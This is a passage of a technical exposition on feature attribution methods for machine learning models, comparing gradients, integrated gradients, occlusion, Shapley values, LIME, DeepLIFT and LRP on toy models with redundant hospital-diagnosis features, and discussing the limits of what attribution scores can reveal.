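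Apart from the last row, the methods agree on A, B, C and F. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) explains this agreement for the complete methods. If a complete method gives zero to any feature that never affects the output, it can return only one set of scores for a model that depends on a single feature, such as A or B. If its scores for a sum of models also equal the sum of its scores for each model, the same is true of any linear model, which covers C and F. For other models, the paper's formula adds a remainder whose size depends on how sharply the function bends. The methods disagree on D and E, the two models that bend.

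### Gradients and saturation

The gradient score of a feature is the rate at which the output changes when we change that feature slightly, ∂f/∂xi. One backward pass through a network computes it for every feature. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the feature's value:

φi = xi · ∂f(x)/∂xi.

Both features equal 1 for our patient, so the two methods return the same numbers.

Model D outputs min(1, x1 + x2). At (1,1) the sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either feature leaves the output at 1 and both gradients are zero. This is called saturation, where the output depends on a feature over its whole range but is flat near the input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1.

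Redundant features make saturation more likely. If the mark alone makes a model confident, the lung signs add little, and vice versa. A gradient of zero for both can then mean that the model has more evidence than it needs. In Model E, the scores are too large instead. Reducing either feature slightly lowers the output by as much as the feature was reduced, so each feature gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 although the output difference to be explained is only 1.

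The gradient separates all six models in the table, but this depends on how the models behave between the four possible inputs, (0,0), (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Suppose we replace model A with x1². The four outputs stay the same, but the gradient for the mark is now 2. If we instead use a function that jumps from 0 to 1 as x1 passes 0.5, the outputs are again the same but the gradient is 0, so the mark looks unused even though the model uses nothing else. No patient has a mark between 0 and 1, so neither the data nor any experiment with real feature values can detect these differences.

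### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients avoids relying on the slope at one point. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

φi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a few dozen to a few hundred points. For the function 1 − e^(−5x), the integral equals the full difference of 0.993, so integrated gradients solves saturation when there is one feature.

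With two redundant features, the same averaging hides how they combine. The path from (0,0) to (1,1) passes through the points (α, α). For each feature, the gradient along it is:

- Model C: 0.5 all the way.
- Model D: 1 until α reaches 0.5, then 0.
- Model E: 0 until α reaches 0.5, then 1.

Plotting the gradient against α would give a different curve for each of the three models, but every curve averages to 0.5, and the score is only that average. So integrated gradients returns (0.5, 0.5) for a model where either feature is enough, a model that needs both, and a model that adds half of each.

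Integrated gradients does not guarantee equal scores for model D either, because it also depends on inputs between the four real ones. The function x1 + x2 − x1²·x2 has the same outputs as D at all four real inputs. Its integrated gradients are 1/3 for the mark and 2/3 for the lung signs, even though the two features are interchangeable at those four inputs.

### Removing features one at a time or in every order

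Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and measures how far the output falls:

φi = f(x) − f(x with xi set to x′i).

Occlusion needs one model evaluation per feature and no gradients. For images, the feature is usually a patch that slides across the picture. For our patient, occlusion evaluates the model at (0,1) and (1,0), the two off-distribution inputs that distinguish the six models.

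Its scores are (0.5, 0.5) for C, (0, 0) for D and (1, 1) for E. The scores for D are the hardest to interpret, because two unused features would also get (0, 0). In this example, though, the model's output goes from 0 to 1 when both features change, so it must depend on at least one of them, and the two zeros mean that each feature can substitute for the other.

That inference fails with a third redundant feature, such as a hospital code x3 that always matches the other two. Model D ignores the code, so occlusion gives all three features a score of 0. A model that outputs 1 when any of the three is present gets the same scores. Distinguishing the two models requires joint ablation, which removes several features at once. When the mark and the lung signs are both removed, model D outputs 0 and the other model still outputs 1. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature that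 can be present or absent. With two features, occlusion and the two known outputs give the model's whole table of four outputs, but with ten features they give only 12 of 1,024.

Baseline Shapley values use all of these combinations. They apply the Shapley formula with v(S) = f(xS, x′rest), so each missing feature takes its baseline value instead of a value drawn from data. With two features, the score of the mark is

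φ1 = ½ [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½ [f(1,1) − f(0,1)].

Every model that fits the hospital data has f(0,0) = 0 and f(1,1) = 1, so this simplifies to

φ1 = ½ [1 + f(1,0) − f(0,1)], and φ2 = 1 − φ1.

The scores depend only on the difference between f(1,0) and f(0,1). C outputs 0.5 for both inputs, D outputs 1 for both and E outputs 0 for both, so all three get (0.5, 0.5), as would a model that output −10 for both. Baseline Shapley values use the same evaluations as occlusion, plus the baseline output, but averaging over the two orders removes the information that would separate these models. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ evaluations for n features, or about a million for 20, so larger problems require sampling.

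Whether the tie between D and E counts as an error depends on what the scores are meant to show. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on hand-built networks, including networks for the logical functions AND, which corresponds to E, and OR, which corresponds to D. Its reference scores start from the number of features that would have to change to flip the output. When all the features are on, the reference scores divide the credit equally among them for both functions.

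Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had an average squared error of zero against this reference for both AND and OR on networks with ten features. Gradient times input had an error of 0.09 for AND and 3.29 for OR. These results are evidence that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide credit as intended, but not that they can distinguish AND from OR when all the features are on, because the reference assigns the same credit in both cases.

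The same experiment shows how much estimation can matter. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same kind of score, but KernelSHAP's error was about 0.35 for both functions, while Shapley sampling's was 0.01. Lee and colleagues say methods based on linear approximations did worse because the models are nonlinear. But an exact KernelSHAP fit would recover the Shapley values even for a nonlinear model, so the number of sampled inputs probably matters too.

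### Fitting a local linear model

LIME fits a linear model to the outputs around one input and uses its coefficients as scores. It creates altered copies of the input by switching some features to their baseline values, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. With z1 and z2 recording which features a copy keeps, it chooses φ0, φ1 and φ2 to minimise

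Σ π(z) · [f(z) − φ0 − φ1·z1 − φ2·z2]²,

where π(z) is the weight of a copy. LIME can add a penalty for using many features, which the calculations here leave out.

Models A, B, C and F are linear, so LIME recovers their coefficients exactly with any weights that allow the intercept and both coefficients to be fitted. For D and E, the result depends on the weights. If each removed feature multiplies a copy's weight by r, then (1,1) has weight 1, (1,0) and (0,1) have weight r, and (0,0) has weight r². The least-squares fit then gives each feature a score of r/(1 + r) in model D and 1/(1 + r) in model E.

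If r = 1, all four copies have equal weight and D and E both get (0.5, 0.5), the same as their baseline Shapley values. If r = 0.5, D gets 0.33 for each feature and E gets 0.67, so LIME distinguishes C, D and E. As r approaches zero, the scores approach those from occlusion. KernelSHAP uses the same fitting procedure, but its weights force the linear model to match the outputs at (1,1) and (0,0). With this baseline, it returns the baseline Shapley values.

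Whether LIME's scores can distinguish the three models thus depends on the setting for how local the explanation should be. With equal weights, the scores are the same for all three. However, the linear model matches C exactly but misses each of the four outputs of D and E by 0.25, a sign that the features interact in D and E. The fitted constant φ0 is also different for each model, at 0 for C, 0.25 for D and −0.25 for E.

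### Passing scores back through the network

DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values at the input with its values at the baseline. If a unit's input changes by Δz and its output changes by Δh, the most common version, the rescale rule, gives the unit a multiplier of Δh/Δz. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios and the connection weights along each route from a feature to the output, adds the products from all routes, and multiplies the total by the feature's change from the baseline.

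In model E, the number entering the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the unit's output rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier, Δh/Δz, is therefore 1/2, and each feature scores 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores. The two methods always agree for a network with one layer of ReLU units, because the number entering each unit changes at a constant rate along the straight path, so the unit's average slope is exactly Δh/Δz. With more layers, the scores can differ.

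The software can also differ from the published method. Lee and colleagues built a classifier in which some features raise the scores of all classes equally, so they have no effect on the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used attribution library, gave these features an average squared score of 62.9 instead of zero, because of a normalisation step applied at the wrong point. The error fell to zero when they applied DeepLIFT to the classifier's scores before they were converted to probabilities, and then normalised.

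LRP also works backward through the network, but it does not explicitly compare the input with a baseline. It starts by assigning the whole output to the output unit as its relevance and then divides this relevance among the units that feed into it, layer by layer. If unit i contributes zij = xi·wij to unit j, where xi is the value of unit i and wij is the weight of the connection, the basic rule gives unit i a relevance of

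Ri = Σj (zij / Σk zkj) · Rj.

Networks also contain constants, such as the −1 in ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The calculations here treat a constant as another contribution that keeps its share of the relevance and passes none to the features. With this convention, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in a ReLU network, as long as no unit is exactly at its bend. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without constants.

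Several variants change how relevance is shared. One adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by values near zero. Another, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions. If that weight grows without limit, only positive contributions count, which is the positive rule in the table. This rule gives model F the same scores as model A. F computes 2x1 − x2, so the lung signs contribute −1 and the rule leaves them out. The mark receives all the relevance, and the scores no longer show that the lung signs count against disease.

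### Two networks that both compute model D

Model D shows how the positive rule responds to the way a network carries out its calculation. Both of these networks output min(1, x1 + x2) for all inputs that are not negative:

- The absence network: 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).
- The counting network: ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

The absence network starts with a constant output of 1 and has one hidden unit that lowers it when features are missing. At (1,1), the unit's input is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the unit outputs 0 and the final output of 1 comes entirely from the constant. Both the basic rule and the positive rule therefore assign all the relevance to the constant and (0, 0) to the features.

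The counting network has one unit that adds the features and another that measures how far their sum exceeds 1. At (1,1), the first unit outputs 2, the second outputs 1, and the network outputs 2 − 1 = 1. Only the first unit contributes positively to the output, so the positive rule gives it all the relevance, then divides that relevance equally between the features, for scores of (0.5, 0.5).

Under the basic rule, the adding unit gets a relevance of 2 and the excess unit gets −1. The adding unit passes 1 to each feature. The excess unit's input is 1 + 1 − 1, so it passes −1 to each feature and 1 to its constant. The 1 and −1 passed to each feature cancel, so the features get (0, 0), as in the absence network.

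DeepLIFT gives (0.5, 0.5) for both networks, although it can give different scores to other pairs that compute the same function.

The counting network's result also changes if we leave constants out of the sum in the denominator. The excess unit then passes −0.5 to each feature instead of −1, so the basic rule gives (0.5, 0.5). The absence network still gets (0, 0), with the small number in the denominator preventing division of zero by zero. So whether LRP distinguishes these networks depends partly on the rule and on how the software treats constants.

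### Fault or evidence about the mechanism?

The two scores under the positive rule differ because the networks use different mechanisms. At (1,1), the features in the absence network raise the output only by keeping the hidden unit inactive, whereas in the counting network they activate a unit that raises the output. Methods that depend only on the function a network computes, such as integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values, cannot detect this difference.

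But a network that ignored both features and always output 1 would also get (0, 0), whereas the absence network's output would fall to 0 if both features were missing. The zeros correctly show that neither feature contributed positively, but it would be wrong to infer from them that the output doesn't depend on the features.

The positive rule can also give credit to a feature the function does not depend on, a problem with LRP that Sarpong and Commey warn about. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2). For non-negative features, this equals x1, so the network is another version of model A. At (1,1), its hidden units output 2 and 1. The positive rule assigns all the credit to the first unit and then divides it equally between x1 and x2, so the lung signs (x2) get 0.5. The basic rule and DeepLIFT both return (1, 0).

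The network adds the lung signs in one unit and subtracts them in another. The positive rule counts only the addition, so the 0.5 reflects a real use of the lung signs but describes only half of the mechanism. Someone who saw equal scores would probably conclude that the two features contribute equally to the prediction, which is false both for the function and for the full set of internal steps.

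Another pair of networks gives a stronger case for treating LRP scores as evidence. Both x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) and x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) compute the larger of the two features, and their outputs match model D on all four possible inputs. The first network passes the mark (x1) straight to the output and adds only the amount by which the lung signs (x2) exceed it. The second does the reverse. At (1,1), both LRP rules assign all the relevance to the feature that the network passes straight through, giving (1, 0) for the first network and (0, 1) for the second.

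Gradients computed by standard software give the same answers here, although a gradient is supposed to depend only on the function. The larger of two features has no gradient where the features are equal, because the function bends there. Software has to choose a slope for a ReLU unit whose input is exactly 0, and usually chooses 0, so the result depends on how the network is written. Integrated gradients has this problem at every point on its path, since the two features stay equal from (0,0) to (1,1). Equivalent networks are guaranteed equal scores only if the function is differentiable along almost all of the path, and perfectly redundant features can break that condition. Occlusion still returns (0, 0) for both networks and baseline Shapley values are still (0.5, 0.5), because neither method uses gradients.

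A difference in LRP scores is a reason to look inside two networks, but it is weak evidence about what they do differently. To interpret it, an investigator has to work out what scores each candidate mechanism would produce under the chosen rule. Anyone who can run LRP can also read the hidden units directly. In the original pair, the hidden values are 0 for the absence network and 2 and 1 for the counting network, and these values are more informative than either set of scores.

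### How the baseline changes the scores

All the scores so far compare a patient who has both features with a baseline that has neither. Sarpong and Commey vary the baseline for the function x1·x2, which matches model E on the four possible inputs. Integrated gradients returns (0.5, 0.5) with a baseline of (0,0) and (0, 1) with a baseline of (1,0), and each result is correct for its baseline. The second baseline already includes the mark, so only the lung signs can explain the difference in output.

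With the baseline (1,0), every complete method that gives zero to unchanged features must return the change from f(1,0) to f(1,1) as the score of the lung signs. The scores of C, D and E are then (0, 0.5), (0, 0) and (0, 1), so integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values now distinguish these three models, which they did not before. But A and D both get (0, 0), and B and E both get (0, 1). Model A uses only the mark, but the mark scores zero because it is also present in the baseline. Running the method again with the baseline (0,1) and combining the results would separate all six models and give the same scores as occlusion.

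Integrated gradients separates all six models in one run if the baseline is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two recorded inputs. C gets (0.25, 0.25), D gets (0, 0) and E gets (0.5, 0.5). Investigators often use the average of the data as a baseline, and (0.5, 0.5) is the average if half the patients are sick. But a patient cannot have half a hospital mark, so the result depends on D outputting 1 and E outputting 0 at an input that never occurs. Networks with the same outputs for real patients could behave differently there.

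Drawing baselines from the data avoids such inputs, at least as starting points. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, averages the scores over many baselines taken from the training data. In this example, half of those baselines are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The (1,1) baselines contribute nothing because they are identical to the input, so each score is half its value under the (0,0) baseline. C, D and E are tied again, at (0.25, 0.25), because only off-distribution baselines separate them. Averaging baseline Shapley values in the same way gives the interventional Shapley values from the previous section.

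For images, a baseline can hide a feature. The factor xi − x′i in integrated gradients is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline, so with a black baseline a black hospital mark gets no credit, however much the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. That helps with a small dark mark but may not help with redundant information spread across the image, as in the X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues. A blurred X-ray could keep the overall brightness that identifies the hospital, and any information that remains in the baseline gets no credit, just as the mark got none with the baseline (1,0).

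The problem also arises in benchmarks. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of zero, which matters a great deal to a model that predicts heart disease, and say a good method should give it a nonzero score. But they compute their reference scores for such features by setting each one to zero and measuring the change in output. If a feature is already zero, this changes nothing, so its reference score is zero. A method could therefore match the reference scores perfectly and still give the heart rate no credit.

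Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers don't report which baseline they used, or when they present the scores as the only correct ones. That is reasonable, since changing the baseline changes what the scores measure. But they go too far in saying that when methods make different choices, disagreement between their scores reflects those choices and not the model. With the same baseline, integrated gradients and occlusion agree on four of the six models (A, B, C and F) and disagree on D and E. The methods are the same in every case, so the pattern of disagreement must reflect a difference between the models: in D and E, the effect of one feature depends on whether the other is present.

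## What one set of attribution scores cannot settle

Integrated gradients, baseline Shapley values and DeepLIFT all gave models C, D and E the same scores, although these models respond differently when one of the two features disappears. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general limit for any method that satisfies two common properties, completeness and linearity. If the class of models is flexible enough, scores from such a method may be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input.

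### Completeness and linearity

Complete scores, as before, add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. With many baselines, the average output over them takes the place of the single baseline output:

Σ φi = f(x) − E[f(X′)], with X′ drawn from the baselines.

Bilodeau and colleagues use a form of linearity that concerns additive models, which compute a separate function of each feature and add the results: f(x) = h1(x1) + ... + hn(xn). A linear method gives feature i the same score in this model as it would if hi were the whole model.

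Together, the two properties leave a method no choice about additive models. By linearity, we can score hi by itself. By completeness, its one feature must then receive the whole difference between the output and the average baseline output, so

φi = hi(xi) − E[hi(X′i)].

The score depends only on the value of h_i at the input and its average over the baselines. Integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP both have the two properties, so they agree on every additive model if they use the same baselines.

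### Attribution as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues consider two tasks for which somebody might use the scores. In the recourse task, a person who was refused a loan wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the model's output. In the spurious features task, an investigator wants to know whether the output responds at all to a feature such as a watermark.

Both tasks concern how the model's output changes when one feature varies within δ of its current value. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant over this range, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. A test takes the attribution scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. For example, a test could reject it whenever the watermark's score exceeds 0.1.

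A test's specificity is the probability that it accepts the null hypothesis when the null is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null when the null is false. A perfect test has 1 for both. A test that rejects at random 30% of the time, regardless of the model, has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. For any such random test, the two add up to 1 whatever the rejection rate.

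The main theorem is that every test based on complete and linear scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

provided the class of possible models is rich enough. Here, "rich enough" means that the class can represent piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments joined at bends. Ordinary networks of ReLU units can do this. Linear models cannot, and for them the scores do reveal the response: the score is the weight times the feature's distance from the baseline, so dividing by that distance gives the weight.

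### Why the scores don't fix the response

The proof exploits the gap between the input and the baselines. It has three steps:

1. Choose any behaviour for hi near the input: rising, falling or flat.
2. Bend hi somewhere outside that neighbourhood, so that its average over the baselines produces whatever score we want.
3. Build one model for which the null hypothesis is true and another for which it is false, with the same scores. The test receives the same numbers for both, so it rejects the null with the same probability, p. Its specificity on the first model is 1 − p and its sensitivity on the second is p.

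To illustrate the second step, suppose the hospital mark can have any brightness t from 0 to 1, the baseline is 0, and the patient's mark has brightness 1. The five piecewise linear functions of t below all output 1 for this patient.

| Function | Output at t = 0 | at t = 0.5 | at t = 1 | Score of the mark | Output as t rises from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | rises |
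| Levels off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays flat |
| Overshoots | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | stays flat |
| Dips | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | rises |

A score of 1 is compatible with all three responses near the input. A score of 0 doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the mark either, because the function that dips has the same score as the constant function.

The theorem shows that no test is guaranteed to do better than chance unless we know more about the model, because for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple model it gets wrong. A test could still do well on the models people train, if training rarely produces functions that overshoot or dip.

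The theorem limits what an investigator can infer from the scores that integrated gradients returns, even though the method satisfies both completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which it does not show.

### Redundancy removes a check on the model

The proof does not require redundant features, but when features are independent, accuracy provides some protection. If brightness varies freely and the correct output rises steadily with it, a model that overshoots will make mistakes on ordinary examples, and the investigator will notice.

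Redundancy takes that protection away. Suppose the lung signs also vary from 0 to 1, always equal the brightness of the mark, and both equal the correct output. Take any function h from the table and let the model be

f(x1, x2) = x2 + h(x1) − h(x2).

When the features agree, the two h terms cancel, so the output is correct for any h. For a patient at (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0), the first three functions give these results.

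| Choice of h | Scores of mark and lung signs | Slope for the mark at (1,1) | Slope for the lung signs at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Levels off | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overshoots | 1, 0 | −2 | 3 |

The three models are perfectly accurate and have identical attribution scores, which assign all of the attribution to the mark. Near this patient, though, the second model responds only to the lung signs. The third responds to both the mark and the lung signs, and a brighter mark lowers its output.

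These models also match model A's outputs at (0,0), (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), so they differ from it only at intermediate values. If a mark is either present or absent, those values never occur, and a feature's score in an additive model then determines how far the output moves when we switch the feature off. The proof therefore needs features that can take many values. For on/off features, such as those in the original hospital example, the ambiguity comes from how the features combine, as in models C, D and E.

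### Experiments on trained networks

A proof that awkward functions exist doesn't show that training produces them, so Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data and computed SHAP and integrated gradients for various features. They then compared the behavior they inferred from the scores with the networks' actual responses. On a wine quality data set, they tested recourse, meaning whether the output increased or decreased with the feature. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they tested whether the output stayed flat or varied as the feature changed.

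The sensitivity and specificity of tests based on the scores added up to about 1, as they would with random guessing.

Accuracy can mislead here. If a network is flat in a feature for 80% of inputs, a test that always returns "flat" is right 80% of the time without using the scores. Some measured accuracies exceeded 0.5 for this reason, but the tests still did no better than guessing would with the same imbalance.

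This is good evidence that the problem affects ordinary networks as well as specially built ones, but it concerns only responses close to an input. If a user asks only how far the output is from its baseline value, and accepts the method's way of dividing that difference, the scores provide the answer by definition.

### Which methods escape, and what they gain

The theorem does not apply to a method that lacks either property, and gradients and occlusion, for example, are not complete. The gradient can be used to answer the recourse question for an extremely small change, but saturation can hide the effect of a larger one.

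Conditional Shapley values are exempt for a different reason. They are complete but not linear in the sense used here. Linearity requires a score of 0 for the lung signs in model A, which the model does not use, but conditional Shapley values gave them 0.25. This does not help identify the model, because they gave all six models the same scores.

So a method can fall outside the theorem and still reveal little. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study more broadly how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all the functions in a class that make the observed prediction, then keep those that would also receive the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, meaning it is less able to fit random labels on points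 drawn from the data.

Gradients fail this test for the class of all differentiable functions. Changing such a function only in a tiny region around the input can give it any gradient at the input without affecting its outputs on a given sample of other points. Gradients become informative if the class limits how steep the functions are and how quickly their slopes change.

SHAP scores depend on a much larger part of the input space, so this local trick doesn't work on them. With d features, the scores give d equations for 2^d − 1 unknown expected outputs, even when the prediction is known. Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP scores are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. For trees with a fixed maximum depth, the scores are informative once the sample used to measure complexity is large enough.

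Real networks probably lie between these extremes, since training favours some functions over others. But a network that is "simple" in a loose sense is not guaranteed to have informative gradients. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are uninformative even for functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line, if tiny, steep wiggles are allowed. Any reduction in complexity also counts as informative, so informative scores may still be consistent with many different models.

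One of their examples closely resembles the hospital problem. Two features are always equal, so the data lie on the diagonal of a square. The possible models are functions that are constant on each cell of a grid and average to zero over the data. Interventional SHAP is uninformative here because changing a model in the cells away from the diagonal can produce the required scores without changing its output for any real input.

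The scores still carry some information about the model. In the hospital example, the same version of SHAP gave models A and B different scores because the models differ away from the diagonal, where the features disagree. Günther and colleagues measure complexity on points drawn from the data, so they show that the scores don't help predict what the model does when the features agree. Somebody who wants to know which feature the model relies on needs to know how it behaves when they disagree.

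They propose supplying more than one set of scores as a remedy. A developer could certify that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated radius of the input. They prove that this guarantee makes gradient explanations informative for functions with bounded slopes. Someone must then verify the guarantee by examining the model throughout that region, not just at one point.

### What direct queries can settle

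Bilodeau and colleagues also give a guarantee for the direct approach they recommend, which is to move the feature and see whether the output changes. It applies to models whose output changes by at most L when the feature changes by one unit. For detecting variation of size ε within a distance δ of the input, n evaluations achieve

specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The specificity is perfect because a model that is constant in the feature never shows a change. The limit on steepness ensures that any variation extends over some minimum range, so each evaluation has a reasonable chance of finding it.

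The number of evaluations needed depends on how small the variation ε is compared with Lδ, the largest change that the limit allows within the range. A sensitivity of 95% takes 14 evaluations if ε is a tenth of Lδ, and 149 if it is a hundredth. Integrated gradients typically uses a few dozen to a few hundred gradient evaluations, which is similar to the query test for one feature. But integrated gradients scores all the features together, while the query test has to be repeated for each one, so it takes far more evaluations for an image with thousands of pixels.

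The guarantee also assumes that the investigator knows L. If the network is steeper than they believe, the queries could miss a narrow spike in its output. When features are redundant, changing one while holding the others fixed creates off-distribution inputs, so the test measures the model's behavior on those inputs.

For on/off features, these difficulties with L and ε disappear, and in the hospital example the evaluations at (1,0) and (0,1) are enough.

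### The missing interaction term

A complete set of scores cannot capture both f(1,0) and f(0,1). The two scores must add up to 1, so only one of them is free to vary. Baseline Shapley values depend on the difference between f(1,0) and f(0,1), but not on their sum.

The interaction term supplies the missing sum:

I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

It measures how far the effect of having both features differs from the sum of their separate effects.

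| Model | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | Baseline Shapley values | Interaction, I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: the average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| D: either suffices | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| E: both needed | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |

In D, each feature alone raises the output by 1, but both together also raise it by 1, so the interaction is negative. In E, the features raise the output only when both are present, so the interaction is positive. With the scores and the interaction term I, we can recover the missing outputs exactly: f(1,0) = φ1 − I/2 and f(0,1) = φ2 − I/2.

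A negative interaction describes how the model combines the features, which is different from redundancy in the data. Models A, B, C and F all have an interaction of 0, even though their input features are perfectly redundant.

The formula belongs to a general decomposition known as the Möbius transform, which *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works out for two features. For a set of features S, the term is

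m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

where T runs over all subsets of S, including the empty set, and v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present. Adding up the terms for S and all its subsets gives back v(S), so the full collection of terms contains everything about the model's outputs on these combinations.

The Shapley value reduces this collection to one number per feature. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that this number combines all the terms that include the feature, with smaller weights for larger sets. Each term is split equally among its members. In model D, the mark gets its own term of 1 plus half of the shared −1, which gives 0.5. In model E, it gets its own term of 0 plus half of the shared +1, which is also 0.5. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) warns that individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergies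 or redundancies among features.

The number of terms grows quickly with the number of features. Each non-empty set of features has one term, so n features have 2ⁿ − 1 terms, of which n(n − 1)/2 are for pairs. Ten features have 1,023 terms, including 45 for pairs, and twenty have 1,048,575, including 190 for pairs. With many features, a complete list would be slow to compute and too long to read.

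A common compromise is to report Shapley interactions, which summarise the terms for sets up to a chosen size. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) places them between Shapley values, which do not capture interactions, and the full list of terms. With a maximum size of two, they would separate C, D and E.

Pairwise interaction scores can still fail to distinguish models when there are three redundant features. Suppose one model averages the mark, the lung signs and a hospital code, while another outputs 1 when at least two of them are present. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both models. In the second model, any two features reinforce each other when the third is absent (+1) and overlap when it is present (−1). The Shapley interaction index averages these effects to 0, which is also its value for every pair in the averaging model.

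Adding interaction terms to the scores does not remove the counterexamples in the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues either. Those models are additive, so every interaction term is zero. The three accurate models built from h would still have identical scores, despite their very different slopes.

### Dropping completeness

Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond to these problems by arguing that completeness and the rule that unused features score zero are too restrictive. Their reason is that these properties, together with linearity, push methods towards gradient times input when a model is nearly linear.

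Their own framework keeps linearity but drops completeness. It starts with simple models that output 1 inside a rectangular region and 0 elsewhere. The investigator decides what score each feature should get for each of these models, and the scores for a continuous model follow from approximating it with many small regions. The result is always a weighted sum of the model's outputs, in some cases a weighted average, so choosing an attribution method means choosing how much weight to give the output at each possible input.

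With two features between 0 and 1, one natural choice leads to

φ1 = ∫₀¹ f(x1, y) dy and φ2 = ∫₀¹ f(y, x2) dy.

Each score is the average output when we fix one feature and vary the other evenly over its values. The six models have the following scores at (1,1).

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lung signs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

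All six models now have different scores, including C, D and E. Without completeness, the two scores no longer have to add up to 1, so they can carry two separate pieces of information.

The scores are harder to read, however. Model A ignores the lung signs, but they get 0.5 because that is the model's average output. In model F they get 0, even though they count against disease. Readers have to compare each score with the model's average output, because taking 0 to mean "unused" would lead them to misread both models.

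Telling the models apart also depends on giving weight to inputs where the features disagree. If the weights follow the data, the average output for patients with the mark is f(1,1), and every model scores (1, 1). When features vary continuously, each score is still a single average over many inputs, so models that respond differently near the patient can get the same scores under any fixed choice of weights.

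Taimeskhanov and Garreau acknowledge that no single choice of weights will generally be best for all models. They suggest choosing weights by how well the resulting scores recover the features a model uses. This requires models for which those features are already known.

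## Testing by removing features

Attribution scores summarise a model's outputs on altered inputs by averaging them, which loses information. An investigator can keep that information by reading the outputs directly. The investigator then has to choose which features to remove and what to replace them with, and redundancy complicates both choices.

### Removing features alone and together

To test a single prediction:

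1. Remove each feature by itself and leave the others in place.
2. Remove features together if they might be able to replace one another.
3. Keep each feature by itself and remove all the others.
4. Compare the pattern of outputs with the patterns that different models would produce.

Testing model D requires more than single removals, which leave its output at 1 for the patient with both the mark and the lung signs. Removing both features lowers the output to 0, so D depends on at least one of them. The keep-only tests both give 1, so either feature is enough by itself. The same tests give 0.5 for model C and 0 for model E.

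With two features, removing the mark is the same experiment as keeping only the lung signs. With more features, they are different experiments. Suppose we add a hospital code that always matches the other two features, and compare four models that all output 1 when every feature is present.

| Features left in place | Mark or lungs | Any of the three | At least two | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
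| Any two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Mark only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Lung signs only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Code only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing any single feature leaves the first three models at 1, so single removals cannot distinguish them. The keep-only tests distinguish all four models, including the last two, which had identical Shapley values and pairwise interactions.

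A feature that fails a keep-only test may still matter. For example, no feature is enough alone in the "at least two" model, yet the model uses all three. To show that the first model ignores the code, we have to check that removing it never changes the output, whichever other features are present. That takes four comparisons with three features, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ with n features.

### Cutting the number of tests

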